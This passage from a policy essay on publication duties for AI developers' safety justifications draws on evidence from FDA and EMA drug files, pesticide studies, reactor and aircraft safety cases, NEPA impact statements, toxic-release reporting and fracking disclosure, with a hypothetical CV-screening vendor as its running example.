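1. Announce the duty before developers submit anything, apply it only to later releases, and don't promise permanent secrecy. Developers would then find it hard to claim that they expected confidentiality.
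2. Exempt genuine trade secrets, or allow an override only where the public needs the information to judge a serious hazard. Compensation should be available if a court finds a taking.
3. Require facts about the developer's own system, such as error rates for named groups, and specify how to measure them. A developer should not have to describe what its customers or suppliers do unless it already has that information.
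4. Connect the facts to a decision that buyers or users make. For a catastrophic risk to people who never use the product, the state should prepare to defend the duty under strict scrutiny.
5. Collect evidence before passing the law that publication reduces harm and that voluntary reports or state testing would not work as well. California's evidence helped it to save the Scope 1 and Scope 2 requirements, and its lack of evidence hurt it on Scope 3.
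6. Put any duty to publish opinions or predictions in a separate provision, and state that the rest of the law survives if a court strikes that provision down.

The vendor would then publish the 16% and 10% error rates, the method it used to measure them and the 22% figure for recruiters working alone. It would not have to state that the gap is tolerable. If the state licensed such products, the licensing authority could publish its own reasons for accepting or rejecting the gap, as the Ninth Circuit suggested California could do with its view of glyphosate. The applicant could then dispute the reasoning of the officials who let the product onto the market.

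## What happened when product safety files were opened

Regulators of medicines, pesticides and nuclear reactors have long made companies argue in writing that a product is safe before they approve it. Over the past 20 years, they have opened many of these files to the public, at least in part. Outsiders have found mistakes in the files, some of them serious, as supporters of a publication duty for AI would expect. Opponents would expect companies to have invented less, but hardly anyone has measured this.

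### Trials that companies did not mention

When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it has to post its reviewers' reports online within 30 days. These reports are the agency's account of the company's evidence, and the company's own trial reports stay private. Outsiders can still learn a lot from the FDA's reports. *Methods for the Drug Effectiveness Review Project* describes how a team that compares drugs looks for unpublished trials by checking the trials in the FDA's reports against those in medical journals. The team also notes that the agency sometimes posts the reports late and has few for drugs approved before 1997.

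Erick Turner and colleagues used the same approach in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008). They found 74 antidepressant trials in the FDA's files. The FDA considered 38 positive, and all but one of those appeared in a journal. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 appeared in articles that made the drug look effective, and only three were reported as failures. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when about half had.

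Doctors were mistaken here, but the FDA was not, since its reviewers knew about every trial. Outsiders could correct the doctors' error because the FDA had published its own reading of the evidence. The reports also let outsiders judge the FDA itself. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* used them, along with older files obtained by request, to compare drugs approved in three periods between 1995 and 2017, and found that the FDA had come to approve drugs on the basis of a single main trial more often.

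### Rejection letters

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining what is wrong with the application. Until 2025, the agency normally published such a letter only if it later approved the drug, so investors and patients had to rely on the company's press release, if there was one.

Lurie and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, measured how much the press releases left out. They worked at the FDA and could read the letters. They took all 61 applications that had first received such a letter from one FDA centre between August 2008 and June 2013, broke the letters and press releases into separate statements, and looked for matches:

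- The press releases matched 93 of the 687 statements in the letters, or 14%.
- For 11 letters the company issued no press release, and for another 13 it issued one that matched nothing in the letter.
- The FDA asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness in 32 letters, and 19 of the press releases mentioned it.
- Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug. One press release mentioned this.

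The 14% figure makes the companies look a little worse than they were, because no one would expect a press release, which is much shorter than a letter, to cover every point. But brevity doesn't excuse leaving out the deaths. Companies disclosed even less about letters in which the FDA refused to review an application. A later study, *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), reports that they disclosed 16 of 103 such letters and 35 of the 644 reasons in them.

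These studies suggest that letting AI developers write their own public summaries is risky. The CV vendor could publish two accurate pages that omit the error rates for older applicants, just as six drug companies did not mention higher death rates. It is less risky if the law lists what a summary must contain or if the regulator writes it.

### The FDA's unsteady policy

An FDA task force proposed publishing the letters in 2010, but the agency did not act on it. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, considered the idea and dropped it. According to *An Incomplete Response*, a Life Science Leader column by a campaigner for publication, he said afterwards that redacting the letters would have taken too many staff, and that industry's objections had not been the problem.

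In July 2025 the FDA put about 200 complete response letters in a database. All of them concerned drugs it had later approved, and most were already public (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). The larger change came that September, when the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. It removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information but leaves in the company's name.

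Lawyers soon questioned whether the FDA was allowed to publish the letters. Jungman (2025), in *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics*, notes that an FDA regulation forbids the agency to reveal that an application exists before approving it. In April 2026 the FDA suspended publication after a law firm petitioned it on behalf of an unnamed drug company. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026) reports that the agency resumed publication in July and has asked Congress for explicit authority. On 12 November, Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported what looked like another pause. But two letters sent that month were on the agency's website by 2 December, according to Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*.

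Nobody has repeated the 2015 comparison since publication began, so it is too early to say whether companies have become more honest in their press releases. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns that investors can now compare a company's statement with the letter and sue over the differences, which gives companies a reason to be careful. But redactions limit what investors can compare. BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters* describes a letter about a Rocket Pharmaceuticals gene therapy that the agency had mostly blacked out.

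The episode also shows that a publication policy is fragile when it depends on an official's enthusiasm. An AI law would need to state what the authority must publish and by when, and give it the staff to check redactions.

### Tamiflu and Avandia

Researchers can find more in the company's own trial reports, which often run to thousands of pages. The best-known example is Tamiflu, Roche's flu drug. Governments spent billions of dollars stockpiling it, partly because a Roche-funded analysis of ten trials had found that it prevented complications such as pneumonia. Eight of those trials had never been published in full in a journal.

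In 2009, researchers working with Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, began asking Roche for the full reports of its Tamiflu trials. Roche handed over the last of them in 2013. The resulting review, by Tom Jefferson and colleagues (2014), found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. It found no good evidence that the drug kept people out of hospital.

Not everyone accepted this. Joanna Dobson and colleagues (2015) analysed data on individual patients from Roche's trials, with indirect funding from the company, and found fewer hospital admissions among people who actually had flu. The two sides still disagreed after seeing the same trials, but they could now argue about the evidence and methods, whereas health officials had previously relied on an analysis that hardly anyone could check.

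Tamiflu's American label complicates the case for publication. The FDA had read the trials years earlier and had not let Roche claim on the label that the drug prevented complications. The label was public, so officials buying the drug could have read it and asked why it was more cautious than the journals.

Avandia, a diabetes drug made by GlaxoSmithKline, is a better example of outsiders prompting a regulator to act. After New York's attorney general sued over hidden trials of a different drug, the company agreed in 2004 to put its trial results in a public register. Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials of Avandia from the register and other sources, and reported in 2007 that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. The company had given the FDA a similar analysis in 2006, but the public had not heard about it. In 2010 European regulators took Avandia off the market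 and the FDA restricted its use.

The FDA lifted most of those restrictions in 2013, after a second look at a large trial failed to confirm the danger. Outsiders can therefore raise alarms that later evidence weakens or shows to be false, and an AI developer would reasonably worry about this. However, the regulator had been considering a possible risk of heart attacks that was unknown to patients and their doctors, who had to decide every day whether to use the drug.

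### When the regulator checks redactions

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, adopted Policy 0070 in 2014. Under this policy, the agency publishes the clinical reports in a company's application once the EU has decided whether to allow the drug, or once the company has withdrawn the application. The company proposes redactions and has to justify each one, and the agency decides which to accept.

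The EMA's report on the first year of publication is some of the best evidence on how much of a safety file is a real trade secret. The agency accepted 24% of the commercial redactions that companies proposed, and even the proposed redactions covered very little of the files. It published about 99.99% of the 1.3 million pages without any commercial redaction.

This supports Hattingh's proposal that an official should review AI developers' redactions, but it doesn't prove that AI files contain equally few secrets. Clinical reports describe how patients fared. The manufacturing details that a rival would most want are in another part of the application, which the EMA does not publish. The CV vendor's error rates and test results resemble a clinical report, while a frontier developer's account of its training methods is more like the manufacturing section.

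The policy has also been expensive to run. The EMA stopped publishing most reports in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and started again in 2023.

Anyone can also ask the EMA for a document under the EU's freedom-of-information rules. PTC Therapeutics went to court to stop the EMA from releasing a clinical study report on a human medicine, and MSD Animal Health and Intervet did the same for toxicology reports on a veterinary one. The EMA had approved both products and had agreed to release the reports with some redactions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the companies argued that each entire report should be presumed confidential.

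The court ruled for the EMA in January 2020, holding that the agency did not have to apply a presumption of confidentiality. A company must therefore explain how releasing particular passages would harm it. Bore (2020) notes in *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents* that the court departed from the opinion of its Advocate General, who had surprised many observers by siding with the companies.

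The rulings would not help the 57-year-old applicant much, because the rules cover only documents held by EU bodies, and the CV vendor's file would be with the vendor or a national authority. They matter more to frontier developers, who send their model reports to the Commission's AI Office, where a journalist could request one. The AI Act's confidentiality rules would give the Commission grounds to refuse, and the court has accepted general presumptions of secrecy in some other fields, such as merger control. It is unclear how the court would treat a model report.

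The United States may be moving in the same direction. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, reports that Gabriela Lenarczyk and colleagues propose that drug companies identify each redaction they want by page and line, give reasons, and leave the final decision to the FDA. They also propose that the FDA write a short, neutral summary whenever redactions make a letter unreadable. Such summaries would be useful for AI too, because readers would still learn roughly why a fully redacted page mattered.

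### Errors in pesticide studies

The clearest case of outsiders finding something that regulators had missed is chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that farmers used for decades. Its maker had paid for a study of its effects on the developing brains of rats, and regulators had accepted the study's reassuring conclusion. Axel Mie, Christina Rudén and Philippe Grandjean obtained the raw data through a freedom-of-information request. In 2018 they reported that one brain measurement had changed at every dose tested, a change the study's summary did not mention. The European Food Safety Authority raised concerns about the same measurement the following year, and the EU let the insecticide's approval lapse in January 2020.

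Mie and Rudén later compared the files that companies had submitted to American and EU regulators. In 2023 they found that companies had submitted 35 studies of effects on the developing brain to American regulators but had not disclosed nine of them to the EU when they should have. European officials could not have noticed the omissions from the files they had.

The case of glyphosate, the weedkiller in California's dispute over cancer warnings, was less conclusive but did more to change the law. In 2015 EFSA concluded, based partly on unpublished industry studies, that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. A researcher and four members of the European Parliament asked for those studies. When EFSA withheld parts of them, both the researcher and the members sued.

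They won in March 2019. Under EU law, the public interest is presumed to outweigh commercial secrecy when information concerns emissions into the environment. The EU's General Court held that this covered the studies, because farmers spray glyphosate outdoors and people are entitled to know what it may do to them. The judges applied this public-interest override without much difficulty, and Hattingh wants a similar one for AI.

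Outsiders' findings from the glyphosate data are disputed. The statistician Christopher Portier, a paid consultant to lawyers suing Monsanto, said in 2017 that the authorities had overlooked eight significant increases in tumours. EFSA rejected his analysis, and the EU renewed its approval of glyphosate in 2023.

### Publishing before the decision

More than a million Europeans signed a petition against glyphosate, which also asked for more openness about the studies behind pesticide approvals. The EU responded with Regulation (EU) 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021. It covers pesticides, food additives, genetically modified crops and similar products. Unlike the EMA, EFSA has to publish the company's studies while it is still assessing them, so this is the closest existing match to publishing a justification before an AI system's release. A claim of secrecy goes through these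 steps:

1. Before a study starts, the company notifies EFSA of it. A company that later leaves the study out of its application has to explain why.
2. The company applies with two versions of its file, a complete one and one with the passages it considers secret blacked out. It can claim secrecy only for a short list of subjects, mainly its manufacturing process, its commercial links, its sourcing and business strategy, and the exact composition of the product where that does not matter for safety. It must also give evidence that disclosure could harm it significantly.
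3. Once the application is valid, EFSA publishes the blacked-out version at once, without waiting to check the claims. It then asks the public whether other relevant studies exist.
4. EFSA examines each claim. If it plans to reject one, it tells the company why, and the company has two weeks to respond or withdraw its application.
5. EFSA gives a reasoned decision within ten weeks of receiving the claim. It publishes the passages it has refused to protect, after a further wait of at least two weeks.
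6. The company can ask EFSA to reconsider and can then go to court. The disputed passages stay secret while EFSA reconsiders.
7. Before EFSA issues its scientific opinion, it checks the secret passages again. It has to release any that form part of its conclusions about foreseeable effects on health or the environment.

For a new pesticide ingredient, the national authority leading the assessment decides on the claims instead.

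If a licensing authority handled the CV vendor's application this way, it would put the public version online on the first day. That version would include the error rates, because they are not on the list of permitted secrets. The vendor might black out its grading instructions, arguing that they are equivalent to a manufacturing process. A union could submit evidence about older applicants before the authority decided, which is much more useful than complaining after employers have bought the product.

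The first step, requiring the vendor to register each test in advance, would expose selective reporting, which redaction rules can't do. The vendor might have tested its system on three sets of applications and reported only the most flattering result. Nobody could tell this from the file, however complete, but the register would show that two results were missing.

The fourth step is also well designed because it lets a company withdraw its application if it would rather keep its secret than sell its product in the EU. EFSA then does not publish the disputed passages. This makes it harder for a company to argue, as Monsanto did in the US Supreme Court, that the authority has seized its property.

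The procedure has taken applicants time and added to their paperwork, and there is little evidence so far on how often public comments change EFSA's conclusions. The chlorpyrifos case suggests comments could sometimes change them, but only if the published studies include the raw data.

### Summaries of medical devices

The EU takes a lighter approach to implants and the riskiest class of medical devices. The manufacturer writes a summary of safety and clinical performance, an outside assessor confirms its content, and the summary goes into a public database. It must cover the device's purpose, the clinical evidence, the remaining risks and any alternative treatments. If patients need the information, the manufacturer adds a section in language they can follow.

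This is roughly the public document that the CV vendor's applicant needs. The duty to discuss alternatives is especially useful, because it would make the vendor compare its software with better training for recruiters. But most software that helps doctors diagnose patients is in a lower device class and does not need a summary.

A summary can't do much about a dishonest author. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from its assessor, and it would have hidden it from readers of a summary too. The scandal was one reason the EU tightened its device rules.

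### Reactors and aircraft

Safety cases come from engineering, and their record there is mixed. In Britain, a company that wants to build a new type of nuclear reactor can have regulators assess the design before anyone chooses a site. The company publishes its safety case online, without the parts that would help terrorists or competitors, and must respond to public comments. The regulators publish their own assessments, including the problems they want the company to fix.

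Regulators raised the most prominent problem to emerge in this way. In 2009 British, French and Finnish officials jointly objected that the systems for running the EPR, a French reactor design, were too closely connected to those meant to shut it down in an emergency. The designers had to change the systems. The case is evidence that competent officials find serious flaws and can explain them in public without giving away the design. It offers little support for public comment, since few outsiders can assess a reactor's control system.

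The Nimrod disaster shows what can go wrong when nobody reads a safety case critically. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had written the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, which had paid another company, QinetiQ, to act as independent adviser.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people responsible assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the document as paperwork that would confirm this. BAE Systems handed it over with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ supported it anyway. The people who wrote it had considered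 the part of the aircraft where the fire probably started, but failed to recognise the danger.

Confidential review by a paid assessor failed here, which is a problem for anyone who would rely on it for AI. Even a reader who knew nothing about aircraft could have asked why so many hazards were still open. But the ministry could hardly have published a list of a military aircraft's weak points, and a company determined to produce paperwork can also produce it for the public. Haddon-Cave wanted the documents to be shorter, easier to understand, and renamed "risk cases" so that authors would stop setting out to prove that something was safe. Greenblatt argues for risk reports because of the same worry.

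### What tobacco companies kept back

Unlike companies under all these regimes, cigarette makers had no duty to hand over evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* quotes one executive who wrote that "doubt is our product". The findings of the companies' own research on smoking became public decades later, mainly through documents that came out in lawsuits. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, and payments over the following 25 years were $200 billion to $240 billion, according to the report.

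Tobacco is an extreme case, because the research threatened the whole product. An AI developer that finds a fault can usually fix it and keep selling. The California report says it is not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives, and notes that many have published safety frameworks. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off on some platforms, which no tobacco company of the 1950s would have done. The history still shows that voluntary disclosure is least reliable for the worst findings, which the public most needs to see.

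### Did innovation suffer?

Drug companies warned for years that opening their files would discourage research. The FDA has published its reviews of new drugs for decades, and the EMA has published companies' clinical reports since 2016, yet companies still develop new drugs and apply to sell them in both markets. This suggests that opening the files did not do great damage, but it is weak evidence. Many other things affect how much companies invest, so a moderate loss would be hard to detect, and no good study isolates the effect of disclosure.

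Some of the drawbacks of publication are clear. Someone has to redact the documents, and a company may lose an advantage if rivals learn that it has applied for approval. Jungman expects publishing rejection letters to complicate decisions about what to submit and when. Eva Temkin, a lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert*, argues that publishing the letters may also hinder discussion between companies and the FDA. The same worry about frankness exists for AI, and in both fields it is so far a prediction.

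Disclosure also has benefits. Joshua Krieger found in *Trials and Terminations* (2021) that drug companies are more likely to abandon a project after a competitor's similar project fails. This saves money and can spare patients a pointless trial.

Openness has also harmed these companies less than might be expected, because the law protects them in other ways. A rival can read a published study of a drug or pesticide, but for a period of years it generally can't use that study to get its own product approved, which is the main thing it would gain by copying. An AI law could similarly forbid vendors to rely on each other's published tests when applying for a licence, but it could not stop a rival from learning a training technique and using it.

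### Where the comparison with AI fails

Drug regulators and companies broadly agree on how to test a medicine. They compare patients who take it with similar patients who don't, and they choose in advance what to measure. The Cochrane team could reanalyse Roche's trials because the reports followed a format that any specialist would recognise. A CV-screening product can be tested in a fairly similar way, since a vendor can compare error rates for different groups. There is no accepted test for catastrophic risks from frontier models, so outsiders would first have to argue about whether the developer had measured the right thing. That argument may be worth having, but it is less likely to lead to a clear correction like the one for antidepressants.

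Drug and pesticide makers also need a licence to sell their products, so they put up with demands for data. A regulator that learns of a mistake can act on it, as the EU did with chlorpyrifos. No authority licenses CV software or frontier models in this way. An outsider who found a similar flaw in an AI developer's file would have to rely on the developer, a court or the press taking an interest.

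Patents are another difference between drugs and AI. A drug company normally patents a molecule long before its trial reports become public, so a competitor that reads them still can't copy the drug. AI developers protect many of their methods only by keeping them secret, so publishing those methods would leave them unprotected. This is a good reason to give training methods, though not test results, more protection than the EMA gives to clinical reports.

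Finally, medicines change slowly. Jefferson and colleagues published their review about 15 years after Tamiflu went on sale, and it was still useful because doctors were prescribing the same drug. A frontier developer may replace its best model within months, before EFSA's ten weeks for secrecy claims and a careful reanalysis could both be finished. Outsiders would often be correcting the file on a model that few people still used. But developers tend to use the same tests on successive models, so finding a fault in a test too late for one model could still keep the developer from repeating the mistake with the next.

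## Whether environmental disclosure changed what companies did

Publishing a safety file lets outsiders look for mistakes in it. Supporters of a publication duty also expect developers to behave better when the public is watching, and environmental law offers a good test of this. Since 1970 the United States has required very different kinds of disclosure, including long predictions about a project's effects, yearly figures on toxic releases, reports to water customers and lists of fracking chemicals. Pollution often fell after companies had to publish figures, though researchers dispute how much publication contributed. There is much less evidence that publishing a long argument had the same effect.

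### Impact statements

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, created the closest environmental equivalent of a justification statement. A federal agency must write an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action that will significantly affect the environment, such as building a highway or approving a mine on federal land. From 1978 to 2025, regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, set out the steps:

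1. The agency announces that it will prepare a statement and asks the public what it should study.
2. It publishes a draft, which predicts the effects of the project and of the alternatives, including doing nothing.
3. Anyone can comment for at least 45 days.
4. The agency publishes a final statement with its answers to the comments.
5. It waits at least 30 days, then publishes its decision and the reasons.

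The duty to answer comments would be valuable for AI. If a statistician asked how many older applicants were in the CV vendor's test, the vendor would have to respond. But under NEPA, an agency that has answered every comment can still choose the most harmful option. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the law prohibits "uninformed" agency action, not unwise action.

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a government agency writes an impact statement to justify a public decision. The agency has no competitors, and citizens can sue it for doing the work badly. NEPA is therefore a better model for a licensing authority that has to explain why it approved an AI product than for the private company that developed it.

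Critics of NEPA complain mostly about delay. The council reviewed 1,276 statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2018 and found that the process took an average of 4.5 years, with a median of 3.5. Final statements averaged 661 pages. Publication accounts for only part of this. John Ruple and colleagues (2022) studied more than 41,000 Forest Service decisions under NEPA, most of which needed only a shorter review, and often traced delays to small budgets, staff turnover and slow answers from applicants. Lawsuits can add years. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, examined appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022 and found that agencies won about 80% of them, but that the cases ended an average of 4.2 years after the agency's decision, by which time a frontier developer would have replaced its model several times.

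The predictions in these statements have a mediocre record. Paul Culhane and colleagues (1987) checked 239 forecasts from 29 American statements and found that fewer than a third were clearly close to what happened. Few of the others were plainly wrong, but many were too vague to judge. Ralf Buckley (1991) looked only at Australian predictions that were precise enough to test, and found an average accuracy of 44%. Those predictions were less accurate when the damage was worse than expected.

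Agencies had little reason to improve their forecasts, because NEPA does not generally require them to compare a forecast with the result. The CV vendor's statement would improve on this if the vendor had to publish the error rates it recalculates every three months. Readers could then check whether the gap between older and younger applicants stayed where the vendor said it would.

It is hard to tell how often environmental impact statements changed a decision. An agency that expects criticism may drop a bad project before writing a statement, and nobody can count those projects. An agency may also decide first and then write the statement to support its decision.

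NEPA became weaker in 2025. In February, on President Trump's orders, the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its NEPA regulations, effective in April. The act still requires impact statements, but the duties to publish a draft and answer the public's comments came mainly from the regulations. Several agencies have since made publishing a draft optional. A legislature that wanted AI developers to answer their critics would do better to put that duty in the statute.

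In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. An appeals court had found the railway's impact statement inadequate, though it ran to more than 3,600 pages, partly because it did not fully examine the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what a statement should cover and in how much detail, and held that an agency does not have to study the effects of separate projects. The ruling should reduce delay, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to force an agency to improve a poor statement.

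### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress required many American factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they released into the air, water and ground. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first figures in 1989, in a public database called the Toxics Release Inventory. The law did not limit the releases, so any reduction would have to come from the reporting or from some other pressure.

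James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. This suggests that companies cut their emissions in response to investors. But some of the reported cuts may only have been corrections. A company that had overestimated its first figure would have alarmed investors and then reported a large cut once it fixed the mistake.

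By the late 1990s, reported releases of the original chemicals had fallen by nearly half. Researchers still argue about whether the fall was real and what caused it. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025) explain in *Internalizing Externalities* that nobody has comparable data from before the inventory began, so researchers can't tell whether releases were already falling.

Companies also usually estimate their releases instead of measuring them. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors and found that when companies reported large cuts, pollutant levels in the air did not always fall by a similar amount. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid also had suspicious patterns of digits, a sign that some companies may not have reported accurately.

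Other laws changed at the same time, and Linda Bui (2005) concluded that toxic releases from oil refineries may have fallen as a by-product of ordinary limits on other pollutants. Bui and Christopher Mayer (2003) found that the inventory's figures had no significant effect on house prices in Massachusetts. Either residents already knew which factories were dirty, or they paid no attention. The inventory probably did lead some companies to pollute less, but the reported fall of nearly half is not a reliable measure of how much.

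An AI developer could just as easily improve a published figure without improving its product. If the CV vendor told its recruiters to grade more strictly, fewer older applicants would count as well qualified, and those who still did might be the ones its software already ranked highly. The 16% error rate could then fall to 12% with no change to the software. To prevent this, a law would have to specify how the figure is measured and let someone else repeat the test.

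Even honestly reported figures are of limited use if the authority publishes them badly. *Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers as a Cornerstone of Global Chemicals Management* reports that the EU's register combines some chemicals into groups, such as hydrofluorocarbons, so readers can't tell which substance a factory released. The EU register also lacks some years of Swiss data on cadmium and chromium that Switzerland's own register contains. Similarly, if an AI register reported one error rate for "all protected groups", readers couldn't tell what the rate was for each group.

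### Reports to water customers

Drinking water reports provide better evidence. In 1996 Congress required water suppliers to give customers a yearly report listing the contaminants in their water and any violations of the legal limits. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people originally had to mail the report. Smaller ones could usually print it in a newspaper or hand it out on request.

Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) used this difference to study 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the mailing requirement reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. They had data from before the reports began, which studies of the Toxics Release Inventory lack.

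The study covers one state, and large suppliers differ from small ones in ways that may have mattered more after 1996. Suppliers also arrange most of the tests, so a drop in recorded violations does not necessarily mean cleaner water. Still, the effect is large, and complying cost suppliers little more than printing and postage.

Customers could rarely switch suppliers, so competition can't explain the improvement. But they could complain, and many American water suppliers belong to local governments, whose leaders have to win elections. The reports were also easy to judge because they listed each contaminant's level beside its legal limit. The CV vendor's applicants can't choose another vendor either, and they have no vote over this one. A mailed notice with the error rates would help them mainly if a regulator or court would hear their complaints.

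### Fracking and water quality

Fracking means pumping water, sand and chemicals into deep rock to release oil or gas. Federal drinking-water law exempts most of it. Between 2010 and 2015, state after state began requiring drillers to report the location of each new well, the operator's name and the chemicals they used, mostly through an online register called FracFocus.

Bonetti and colleagues tested whether the water improved. They gathered 325,351 measurements taken from rivers, streams and lakes in 16 states between 2006 and 2019, and compared areas with fracking to nearby areas without it, before and after each state's disclosure rule began. They looked at four salts that are abundant in wastewater from fracked wells. Government agencies and other monitoring programmes had taken the measurements, so drillers could not improve the results by changing what they reported.

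After the rules took effect, salt concentrations fell by 9% to 14%, although the drop in bromide, one of the salts, was generally not statistically significant. Concentrations did not fall significantly in areas with only conventional drilling, which the rules did not cover. Salt levels tend to jump three to six months after a company starts drilling a well, when the most wastewater comes up, and this jump shrank by 22%. Spills also became less likely in the four states with data. Companies drilled slightly fewer wells, but more than 90% of the improvement came from cleaner operation.

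The four salts whose levels fell come mainly from the deep rock, not from the chemicals that drillers had to disclose. Bonetti and colleagues argue that disclosure worked by attracting attention. After the rules began, local newspapers wrote more about fracking's effects, environmental groups recruited more volunteers, and protests became more common. Water quality improved more in places that already had a local newspaper or environmental group, and where publicly traded companies owned more of the wells. It also improved more in states that required quicker reports, and after FracFocus became easier to use.

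The improvement cost money. The International Energy Agency has estimated that better wastewater handling adds about $1.6 million to the cost of a well, and that preventing leaks from the well itself adds about $800,000. A well costs $4 million to $12 million in all.

This is the strongest study of whether publication changes conduct, but it has limits. States chose when to adopt their rules, so public anger might have caused both the rules and the cleaner drilling. The study found that pressure rose only after the rules, which makes that explanation less likely. Earlier work by the same researchers found that the salts were already well below toxic levels, so the benefit to health may be small.

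Residents also protected themselves. According to Chicago Booth, researchers found that people in fracking areas bought more bottled water after disclosure. The increase was largest where companies fully disclosed highly toxic chemicals and about as large where they claimed trade secrets, which suggests that withholding the information did not reassure people.

The CV vendor's applicants have no equivalent of bottled water. They also live all over the country, so local newspapers have little reason to cover them as a group, and no public monitoring stations measure discrimination by hiring software. Publication may therefore put less pressure on the vendor than it did on drillers.

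### Whether rivals copied the recipes

Fracking also provides the most direct evidence on whether publication leads to free-riding. A better mix of chemicals can release more gas, and drillers keep their mixes secret instead of patenting them.

*Learning by Viewing?* (Fetter, Steck and colleagues, 2021) studied a change in Pennsylvania's disclosure rules. From February 2011 to April 2012, drillers had to give their recipes to the state, but hardly anyone else could read them. Visitors had to make an appointment weeks ahead and could see about 25 documents a day, and copies could take 18 months or more to appear in the state's online system. After April 2012, drillers had to publish their recipes on FracFocus. The researchers obtained the earlier records and compared 4,862 wells.

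The researchers scored how similar each pair of recipes was, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Recipes from two different companies scored about 0.19 lower than recipes from the same company. The gap narrowed by about 0.013, or 7%, when the second company could have read the first one's recipe, so companies did copy, but on average not very much.

Companies seem to have benefited from copying the most productive drillers. Wells produced more gas if their recipes resembled those drillers' visible recipes. For one company's typical well, moving from the bottom quarter to the top quarter on this measure was associated with 29% more gas per foot. Resembling a recipe that the company couldn't read brought no clear benefit. This is puzzling, because reading a recipe does not itself make a well produce more gas. Fetter and colleagues suggest that the published forms also showed where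 each recipe had worked, so drillers could copy those that suited their own rock. They do not claim to have proved that disclosure caused the gains.

Drillers also tried fewer new recipes. The share of wells with an unusual mix fell from 6.6% to 3.8% after publication became compulsory, and from 10.3% to 3.5% among the most productive quarter of companies, whose experiments rivals copied most. These figures are uncertain because the comparison period before publication lasted only seven months and contained 38 experiments. Companies may also experiment less as they learn what works, whatever the law requires.

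The public can benefit when companies copy each other. In *Secrecy Rules and Exploratory Investment*, Covert and Sweeney model the trade-off for companies exploring for shale gas. Less disclosure reduces free-riding, but companies also make worse decisions because they can't pool what they know. Copying can even be the purpose of a disclosure law. Sorabh Tomar (2023) attributes the fall in emissions under the federal greenhouse-gas reporting programme mainly to companies comparing themselves with and learning from each other.

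Frontier developers therefore have some reason to fear publishing their training methods, since rivals could use them much as drillers used each other's recipes. The result has little bearing on the CV vendor's error rates, because they don't reveal a method that rivals could copy.

### How drillers used the secrecy exemption

Every state in the water-quality study let drillers withhold the names of chemicals they considered trade secrets if they still reported the quantities. In *Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting*, Konschnik and Dayalu (2016) analysed 96,449 forms from the FracFocus registry. Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?* reports that companies withheld 16.5% of the chemicals on forms from 2013 to April 2015, compared with 11% in an EPA analysis of 2011 to 2013. Konschnik had instead expected companies to become more comfortable with disclosure.

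Some of these claims were probably not about trade secrets. Jiang (2024), in *Comply or Explain*, separated drillers that were likely to have secret recipes from those that were not, and checked whether each group withheld less near a water-quality monitor. A real secret is worth the same wherever the well is, so a driller protecting one should withhold just as much near a monitor as elsewhere. Publicly traded drillers that were unlikely to have secrets withheld less near a monitor, by about 37% of the average withholding rate. Jiang found no strong evidence of this among drillers that probably did have secrets.

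The study can't show which claims were false, and it relies on inferences about which companies were likely to have secrets. But the pattern is hard to explain if all the claims were honest. The monitors had more effect in states with stricter procedures for claiming secrecy, and some of the drillers withheld more after local residents had sued them. AI developers have similar reasons to hide an embarrassing test result, and SB 53 has no procedure for checking their redactions.

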